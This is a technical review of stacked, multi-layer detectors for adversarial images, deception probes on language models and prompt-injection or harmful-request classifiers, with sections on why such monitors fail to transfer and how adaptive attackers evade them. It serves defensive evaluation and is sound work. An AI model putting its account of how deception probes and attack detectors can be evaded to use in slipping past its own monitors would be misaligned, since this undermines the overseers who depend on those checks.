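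The experiments covered two networks, three image datasets and four attacks, giving 24 settings. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps. The other two, DeepFool and CW, search for a very small change that still fools the network.

When the training and test attacks were the same, the combination did best in 22 of the 24 settings in the 2021 preprint of *Unity is strength*, and in 21 in the published version. In the published version's other three settings, it was within 1% of the best detector. Replacing the logistic regression with AutoGluon, which can use neural networks and boosted trees, never gave a higher F1.

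Craighero and colleagues then tuned and fitted everything on FGSM and tested on the other three attacks. The table shows their results for BIM with DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Detector | Fitted to | AUROC on BIM |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 scores | BIM | 0.995 |
| All 12 scores | FGSM | 0.603 |
| Mahalanobis only | FGSM | 0.981 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality only | FGSM | 0.315 |

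An AUROC of 0.315 means the detector usually ranked BIM pictures as less suspicious than ordinary ones. Any weight the combiner gave to such a reversed score would have lowered the result.

The useful layers also differed between attacks. In DenseNet, the middle layers were best at detecting FGSM on all three image datasets, while the last layer seemed to matter most for BIM. For DeepFool and CW, the best layers depended on the dataset. Craighero and colleagues conclude that the best weights for the logistic regression are specific to the attack, and Lee and colleagues' layer weights had a similar weakness.

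However, this result isn't evidence against combining layers in general, because the Mahalanobis detector in the table is itself a logistic regression on four layer scores, with weights also fitted on FGSM. The loss could also have come from the base detectors. Craighero and colleagues used FGSM to choose the number of neighbours for local intrinsic dimensionality, the size of the pixel changes for the Mahalanobis score and two settings of the support vector machine. Poor choices could have made the scores less useful before they reached the combiner. Refitting only the combiner on BIM would show how much of the loss came from its weights.

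The combination had the highest AUROC in seven of the 18 transfers from FGSM, and the support vector machine did best in most of the others. The combination held up better after training on a stronger attack. Craighero and colleagues produced 800 further adversarial examples with a version of CW designed to cause confident mistakes by the image classifier, not the detector. On these examples, the combination trained on the ordinary CW attack ranked first for DenseNet on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and second for every other pairing of network and dataset. Every detector trained on FGSM failed on the DenseNet and SVHN pairing, so the choice of training attack mattered more there than whether the detector combined several scores.

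### Training prompts and types of deception

In language models too, the choice of training data can affect a probe's performance more than the choice of layer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained deception probes on short factual statements, each presented once after an honest system prompt and once after a dishonest one. (A system prompt is text placed before a conversation to tell the model how to behave.) The earlier comparison used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, where the prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer explained 2.7%. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%.

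The standard pair of prompts has the model pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. A probe trained with this pair had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the model lies on instruction, but only 0.374 on questions that pressure the model to lie about facts. A probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697 on the same questions.

The activations contained the information needed to detect these lies. With the same model, probes trained on part of a test dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it for nine of the ten datasets. The standard probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over. Adding more layers might not have helped much, because detectors trained on the same two prompts could all make the same mistake.

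Matching probes to types of deception also worked to some extent when the type was known in advance. In a test with generated examples of 16 types, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 types, but it ranked among the top three probes for only eight. A builder could therefore stack probes for different types of deception instead of, or as well as, probes for different layers. Some of these probes would add little to each other, since six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, formed a group with an average correlation of about 0.85. A builder could reasonably start with one probe from each such group. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* suggests combining specialised probes but doesn't test a combination.

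### Leaving out one source at a time

To estimate performance on new kinds of target, the builder can hold out a whole source of data, such as one attack, dataset or type of deception, instead of a random fold. The builder trains the system on the other sources, tests it on the one held out, and repeats this for every source. If a source contains only targets, the test also needs ordinary inputs, preferably from a source the system hasn't seen either.

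The inner folds, which produce the combiner's training scores, should also hold out whole sources. Otherwise the combiner learns how well each layer's detector performs on familiar sources rather than on new ones. With five sources and 32 layers, each of the five outer rounds needs four inner fits and one refit per layer, for a total of 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 detector fits.

The table gives made-up AUROCs for a detector of harmful requests.

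| Held-out source | Best single layer | Plain average | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Role-play | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Translated requests | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Encoded text | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| **Mean over sources** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| **Random folds, for comparison** | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

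The stack beats the plain average under random folds but loses to it when whole sources are left out. Even then, the stack does best on direct requests and role-play, so the choice depends on which kinds of target the builder expects. The average's overall lead of 0.04 is also uncertain, because it varies so much between sources that its standard error is about 0.03. Adding sources would reduce this error, but collecting more examples from the same five would hardly change it.

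Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran this kind of test on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The task was to detect harmful requests and attempts to hijack or trick a language model. A logistic regression probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. In three other models, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

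This is partly because most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the label right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the last layer's activations 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell on five datasets that mix the two classes, by an average of 12.5 percentage points.

Fomin also compared layers. The next table shows accuracy on four of the held-out datasets and the average over all of them, weighted by size. Fomin numbers the layers from 0, so layer 31 is the last.

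| Held-out dataset | Layer 19 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA: instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 7.4% | 14.2% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| LLMail: instructions hidden in emails | 58.4% | 72.1% | 84.0% | 71.4% |
| InjecAgent: instructions hidden in tool results | 88.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| AdvBench: direct harmful requests | 93.5% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
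| All datasets | 71.6% | 74.2% | 82.3% | 81.8% |

The best layer clearly depends on the source, but even if a builder could pick the best of Fomin's five layers for each unseen dataset, average accuracy would rise only from 82.3% to 83.8%, so most of the errors would remain. The variation between sources seems to favour combining layers, which could be more accurate than using any one of them, but Fomin tested only single layers.

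At a fixed threshold, the last-layer probe's false positive rate also varied: it was 0.4% on one unseen set of ordinary instructions and 17.4% on an unseen collection of company emails. A builder should therefore report the rate for each held-out source of ordinary inputs, not just an average.

Leaving out one dataset can still be too easy a test if a similar one stays in training. Fomin's probe caught 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when they were left out one at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out together. The builder should hold out a whole type of attack if several datasets contain it. The builder also has to remove duplicates across datasets, since Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in other datasets.

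If the builder uses held-out sources to choose layers or penalties, the final test needs another source that was not used to make those choices. None of these tests can measure performance on a kind of target that differs from every available source.

### Mixed training sets

The most direct remedy is to train on more kinds of target. In the two-layer example, training on equal numbers of the two kinds would lead to equal weights and an AUROC of 0.89 on both. Compared with the original results, that is 0.04 lower on the first kind and 0.14 higher on the second.

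Hollinsworth and colleagues followed this approach for their lie-detection probes, with a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with follow-up questions added, and some of the others come from games in which models deceive each other. Most of the material is still simple tests or situations that don't realistically reflect how a leading model is used, so even a large and varied dataset can miss the conditions in which a system will run.

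The number of examples is a poor guide to variety. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ mainly in the make-up of their training data. One was trained on simple statements about cities and translations, and the largest training set had 129,776 responses. The number of examples matters less than whether the data separate lying from other things that tend to accompany it, such as playing a role.

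Adjusting the existing data seems to help much less. Fomin tried seven standard methods, such as giving small datasets more weight or removing the directions in the activations that identify a dataset. Average accuracy on held-out datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Removing those directions improved detection on LLMail by 21 points but reduced it on InjecAgent by 34 points, which suggests that the probe had been using some of them to detect attacks.

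### Shrinking towards equal weights

If no other kinds of target are available, the builder can limit how far the combiner's weights depart from a plain average. An ordinary L2 penalty doesn't do this. In the two-layer example, however strong the penalty was, the weights would stay in the 4 to 1 ratio that reflects the training targets.

The penalty has to apply to differences between the weights instead. The combiner minimises

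log loss + λ · Σₖ (wₖ − w̄)²,

where w̄ is the average of the weights. At λ = 0 this is plain logistic regression, and as λ grows, the combiner approaches a plain average of the standardised scores. To get nearly the same result from standard software, the builder can add the average score, multiplied by 100, as an extra input and use an ordinary L2 penalty. The average then needs only a tiny weight, so the penalty hardly affects it and falls almost entirely on departures from it.

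The table shows the two-layer example with three sets of weights. The last column adds another new kind of target, which has a separation of 2 at the early layer but scores slightly lower than ordinary inputs at the late layer.

| Weights (early, late) | Training kind: 2, 0.5 | New kind: 0.5, 2 | New kind: 2, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted: 0.80, 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Halfway: 0.65, 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
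| Equal: 0.50, 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Shrinking the weights halfway towards equal lowers performance by less than 0.01 on the kind of target used in training and raises it by 0.08 on the first new kind. On the second new kind, performance falls by 0.04, because the late layer gets more weight when its score has reversed. Shrinkage is therefore a hedge that works when the builder has little idea which layers will reveal the next kind of target. It can't repair a base detector that has failed, as local intrinsic dimensionality did on BIM.

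The builder can choose λ by leaving out one source at a time. Craighero and colleagues suggest that weighted averaging might make their system more robust, but they don't test it. The case for shrinkage in layer detectors therefore rests mainly on calculations like these.

### Combining scores without labelled targets

A combiner trained without examples of what it must detect can't become too specialised in one kind of example. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) describes such a method for text classifiers. The method computes a list of distance-type scores, one per layer, for each ordinary training text. An anomaly detector then learns what these lists normally look like, separately for each class. A new text counts as out-of-distribution if its list is unusual for every class.

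The isolation forest, one such anomaly detector, repeatedly splits the data at random and measures how few splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. It can detect unusual combinations of scores as well as high ones. If two layers' scores normally rise together, a text that scores high at one and low at the other will stand out, even if neither score is extreme.

The table shows average AUROCs over more than 180 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, in four languages. Cosine similarity compares a text's activation with the most similar training activation, and rank-weighted depth measures how central an activation is among the training activations.

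| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Plain mean of layers | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Rank-weighted depth | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The isolation forest outperformed the last layer alone for all three scores. The plain mean did badly with Mahalanobis scores, perhaps because it averages them without putting the layers on a common scale, so this result is only weak evidence against averaging standardised scores.

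The best method overall computed cosine similarity at each layer and used rank-weighted depth to score the resulting lists of similarities. Its AUROC of 0.99 beat, on average, even the best single layer chosen with the test data. But it was the best of more than twenty combinations tested on the same benchmark. With Mahalanobis scores, the same way of combining layers reached only 0.81, well below the last layer alone. Without labelled targets, a builder could not have told these two cases apart.

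A detector that uses no labelled attacks doesn't necessarily transfer better to new ones. Craighero and colleagues compared their combination with JTLA, which also uses layer scores but no labelled attacks. The combination did better in every setting where it had trained on the test attack, and in 7 of 12 comparisons when it had trained only on FGSM.

Like the distance scores they build on, these methods can flag harmless texts on unfamiliar subjects, and they may miss a dangerous request written in a familiar style. They suit use as a second alarm alongside a supervised stack, sending unusual inputs to a person for labelling. Any new kind of target found this way can then become another source for training and for leave-one-source-out tests.

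## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

An attacker can study a detector and design inputs to get past it, so a detector that recognises every known attack may still offer little protection. A security test therefore has to include adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the detector.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of attacker. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector knows only the protected network. An attacker with limited knowledge also knows the detector's type and the features it uses, but has to estimate how it behaves. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the detector's architecture, training data and outputs. The paper also cites an earlier study that defeated all ten detectors it examined.

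The usual reason for assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the detector is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) adds that the designs or code of many detectors are already public, and that attackers may be able to infer or steal the rest.

### How Deep Neural Rejection works

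Deep Neural Rejection is a useful case because it applies Wolpert's scheme to network layers specifically for security, and Sotgiu and colleagues tested it with adaptive attacks from the start. They built it for two small ten-class image classifiers, one for MNIST's handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10's photographs. The MNIST system uses the network's last three layers. The CIFAR-10 system uses the last layer and two earlier ones, which they chose to keep the number of features manageable.

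At each of three layers, a support vector machine gives one score for each of the 10 classes. A fourth support vector machine, trained on out-of-fold scores from three folds, combines these 30 scores into a final score for each class. The system rejects any picture whose highest final score is at or below a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold so that the system rejects 10% of clean pictures. This would be too many for most uses, because nearly all rejections would be false alarms if attacks were rare.

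### Why it needs no examples of attacks

All four support vector machines learn only from clean pictures and their correct classes. They can still reject attacks because their scores depend on an activation's distance from stored training examples, called reference points. A reference point's influence at distance d might be exp(−d²), which is 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at 1, 0.018 at 2 and 0.0001 at 3. An activation far from all the reference points therefore gets no strong support for any class.

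A linear classifier's score keeps rising as an activation moves further from the boundary between two classes, so it can give its highest scores to activations unlike any in its training data.

The combiner applies the same principle to the 30 scores, so it can also reject a picture when the layers support different classes. But the system can only reject pictures that produce unusual activations at the layers it reads. If an altered picture of a 7 produces activations typical of a 1 at all three layers, the system will accept it as a 1.

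### How to read a security evaluation curve

A security evaluation curve shows a system's accuracy against attacks of increasing size. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Sotgiu and colleagues measure an attack's size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those values. For example, changing 100 values by 0.1 each gives a size of 1.

For clean pictures, a rejection counts as an error. For altered pictures, the system is correct if it either rejects the picture or assigns it to its original class. The table shows invented results for three systems.

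| Size of change | Last layer only | Stack | Share the stack rejects | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 10% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 93% | 28% | 93% |
| 1 | 70% | 78% | 48% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% | 28% | 84% |
| 4 | 2% | 6% | 5% | 82% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% |

At a size of 1, the stack is correct for 78% of pictures because it rejects 48% and classifies another 30% correctly. Its accuracy rises between sizes 0 and 0.5 partly because rejections no longer count as errors. Crecchi and colleagues saw a similar rise, with slightly altered pictures often ending up far from the training data, where the detectors rejected them.

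The stack's curve falls more slowly than the curve for the last layer alone, so an attacker needs larger changes to defeat the stack. The useful comparison is how large a change each defence can withstand, because every defence fails when the changes are large enough. With no limit on size, an attacker could replace a picture of a 7 with an ordinary picture of a 1 that the system accepts.

For the same reason, if accuracy stays at 82% however large the changes are, as in the last column, the test must have missed successful attacks that certainly exist. It may have missed them for smaller changes too, so the accuracies along the whole curve are probably too high. When Crecchi and colleagues tested detectors on MNIST against an attacker who didn't know about them, the accuracy of several detectors even rose again at the largest changes, because the altered pictures had once more moved away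 from the training data.

A curve that reaches zero passes only a minimum check, because the test may still have missed attacks of moderate size, where the result matters most.

### The original results and the re-test

Sotgiu and colleagues compared Deep Neural Rejection with an unprotected network and with Neural Rejection, an earlier defence that puts one support vector machine on the last layer. They used 1,000 test pictures in each of five runs. The unprotected network was slightly more accurate on clean pictures because it never rejects any. Under attack, both defences did better than the unprotected network, and Deep Neural Rejection did slightly better than Neural Rejection. Both failed when the changes were large enough to make the altered pictures indistinguishable from ordinary ones at the layers the defences use.

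For changes of size 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-10, Deep Neural Rejection rejected fewer pictures than the single-layer defence but was more accurate overall, because it was better at classifying the pictures it accepted. In this range, the advantage of the extra layers would not help a builder who only needs to detect attacks.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-tested Deep Neural Rejection in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They used 100 pictures, changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, and cut the defence's accuracy under attack from 75% to 3%. The standard error of the 75% figure is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the drop. Four of the defence's seven developers co-wrote the paper.

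Pintor and colleagues did not re-test the single-layer defence, so nobody knows whether the slight advantage of three layers would remain. At this size of change, the advantage could be at most 3 percentage points on the same pictures, because the three-layer defence had an accuracy of only 3%. The advantage might be larger for smaller changes.

### Why more layers may not add security

More layers intuitively help because an attacker has to fool several detectors instead of one. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of altered pictures, and their errors are independent. All three will then miss only one altered picture in 1,000. That is a large improvement if the pictures are random, but an attacker needs only one picture that works and can choose which to use. Among 5,000 altered versions of a picture, about five would get past all three detectors.

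The detectors are not independent in practice either, because all their scores depend on the same input. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while Deep Neural Rejection computes only 30 layer scores from it. An attacker can therefore adjust far more values than there are scores to control.

Because the combiner makes one decision from all the scores, an attacker can get a picture accepted without fooling every base detector. A combiner that relies heavily on one layer may be almost as easy to evade as a detector on that layer alone. Adding a layer can even reduce security if its score is easy to manipulate and the combiner has learned to rely on it. The combiner can't learn from clean training data which scores an attacker could manipulate.

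Extra layers can still help by ruling out some of the changes that would fool a single detector, so the attacker needs a larger change. This needs to be tested, and the available evidence is not encouraging.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies pictures altered so heavily that people can no longer recognise them, although the network still assigns the original class with full confidence. On one CIFAR-10 network, a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these pictures when the attacker didn't know about it and none when the attacker did. Mahalanobis detectors at two layers also flagged none when the attack accounted for both layers. Keeping the detector's details secret would not have helped much, since a detector fitted to different data failed in the same way. Borji did not test a trained combiner, but these results show that reading a second layer does not by itself protect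 against an attacker who knows the detector.

More layers don't always help against attackers who ignore the detector, either. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares three sets of features from a CIFAR-10 network, using six standard detectors and 16 fixed attacks. The last hidden layer's features did best with five of the six detectors, ahead of the concatenated activations of all hidden layers. However, concatenation gives a distance-based detector a very long vector, so stacking per-layer detectors might have done better.

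### A plausibility check for strong claims

An assessor often can't repeat an attack test, but can check whether the claimed result is believable. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that if a detector is robust to changes of size ε, then a classifier exists that is robust to changes of size ε/2.

The proof describes how to build the classifier. Suppose the detector accepts a clean picture and classifies it correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within a distance of ε. Given a version altered by at most ε/2, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class the detector assigns to that picture. The search always succeeds, because the clean picture is within that distance. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one, so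 its class must be correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but Tramèr argues that extra computation when classifying a picture is not known to make classifiers more robust. A detector that implies a classifier more robust than any known should therefore arouse suspicion.

Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One of the 12 was Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, which combines scores from several layers. Its results implied a classifier with an accuracy of at least 81% for changes of up to 10/255 per pixel value, while the best classifier at the time reached 59%. The implied accuracy still looks too high, because the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the benchmark data analysed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has an accuracy of 75.28% for changes of up to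 8/255, and larger changes can only lower it.

Tramèr attributes most of these implausible claims to a lack of adaptive attacks. Certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier he cites has 39% accuracy for changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% accuracy for changes of up to 8/255.

The check can expose a claim that is too good, but a more modest claim can pass it and still be wrong. Deep Neural Rejection's original claim of 75% at 8/255 implied a classifier with at most 75% accuracy at 4/255. The best classifiers already reached about 79% at 4/255, so the claim would have passed the check even though it was wrong.

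Tramèr also scores systems more strictly than a security evaluation curve does. A picture counts as a success only if the system classifies the clean version correctly and handles every altered version. A system that rejects everything would score 100% on altered pictures under Sotgiu and colleagues' rule but 0% under Tramèr's.

The theorem needs a measure of distance, which makes it hard to apply to harmful requests. A user can replace every word of a request without changing its meaning, so there is no obvious limit on the size of a change.

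### What the stacked defence costs

A support vector machine of this type compares each new picture with all its reference points. Sotgiu points out in a doctoral thesis that there can be nearly as many reference points as training examples, which increases memory use and computation. Crecchi and colleagues addressed this by replacing each machine with a small network that learns where to place a fixed number of reference points. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10.

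| Defence | Reference points | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 5,257 | 0.915 |
| Last layer only, compact | 100 | 0.911 |
| Three layers, stacked | 25,555 | 0.913 |
| Three layers, compact | 900 | 0.892 |

The stacked defence stores almost five times as many reference points as the single-layer one, with no gain in clean accuracy. Its combiner alone has 10,000, one for every training picture. Each is a list of 30 scores, so comparing against them takes less computation than comparing against full activations. The total of 900 reference points for the compact version seems to leave out another 100 in its combiner.

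The compact version has about 1/28 as many reference points, but its clean accuracy is 2.1 percentage points lower. The compact single-layer defence is more accurate than this compact version and has a ninth as many reference points. These accuracies presumably ignore rejections, since a system that rejects 10% of clean pictures can't exceed 0.90 if rejections count as errors.

Crecchi and colleagues found that the compact versions performed about as well under attack as the originals. Pintor and colleagues re-tested only the original stacked defence, and the compact one may be just as vulnerable. A builder choosing between the two can rely more on the difference in computation than on either security result.

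### What to require before accepting a security claim

Following published guidelines does not guarantee a sound test. Sotgiu's thesis notes that re-tests found overestimated robustness in 13 defences published after such guidelines appeared. An assessor should ask for the following:

1. **A stated attacker.** The report should list what the attacker knows, and the main result should assume full knowledge of the network, the base detectors, the combiner and the threshold. Results for less informed attackers are useful extras.
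2. **Attacks on the complete system.** An attack that fools the network but ignores the detector says little about the detector's security. *GraphRectify* (2026), a recent method for reusing detectors across networks, includes attacks on the classifier and detector together in its final evaluation.
3. **A full curve.** It should continue until accuracy reaches zero, and show rejections separately from correct classifications. If accuracy levels off above zero, the developers should fix the test before drawing any conclusions from it.
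4. **Evidence that the test worked.** *Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that checks the reliability of a robustness test before running it in full. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing such checks doesn't rule out a stronger attack.
5. **Several kinds of change.** A defence may withstand tiny changes to every pixel but fail against larger changes to a few. The overall result should count an input as safe only if the system handles every kind.
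6. **The same effort against simpler detectors.** The best single layer and the plain average each need an adaptive attack of their own. Reusing attacks designed for the stack would make the simpler detectors look more secure than they are.
7. **A threshold from held-out clean data.** One of Borji's detectors seemed to resist adaptive attacks, but only because its threshold came from the data used to fit it. Its true false positive rate was 77%, not the intended 5%.
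8. **An independent re-test.** The testers should have full access to the system, enough time to adapt their attacks to it, and permission to publish the result if the defence fails.
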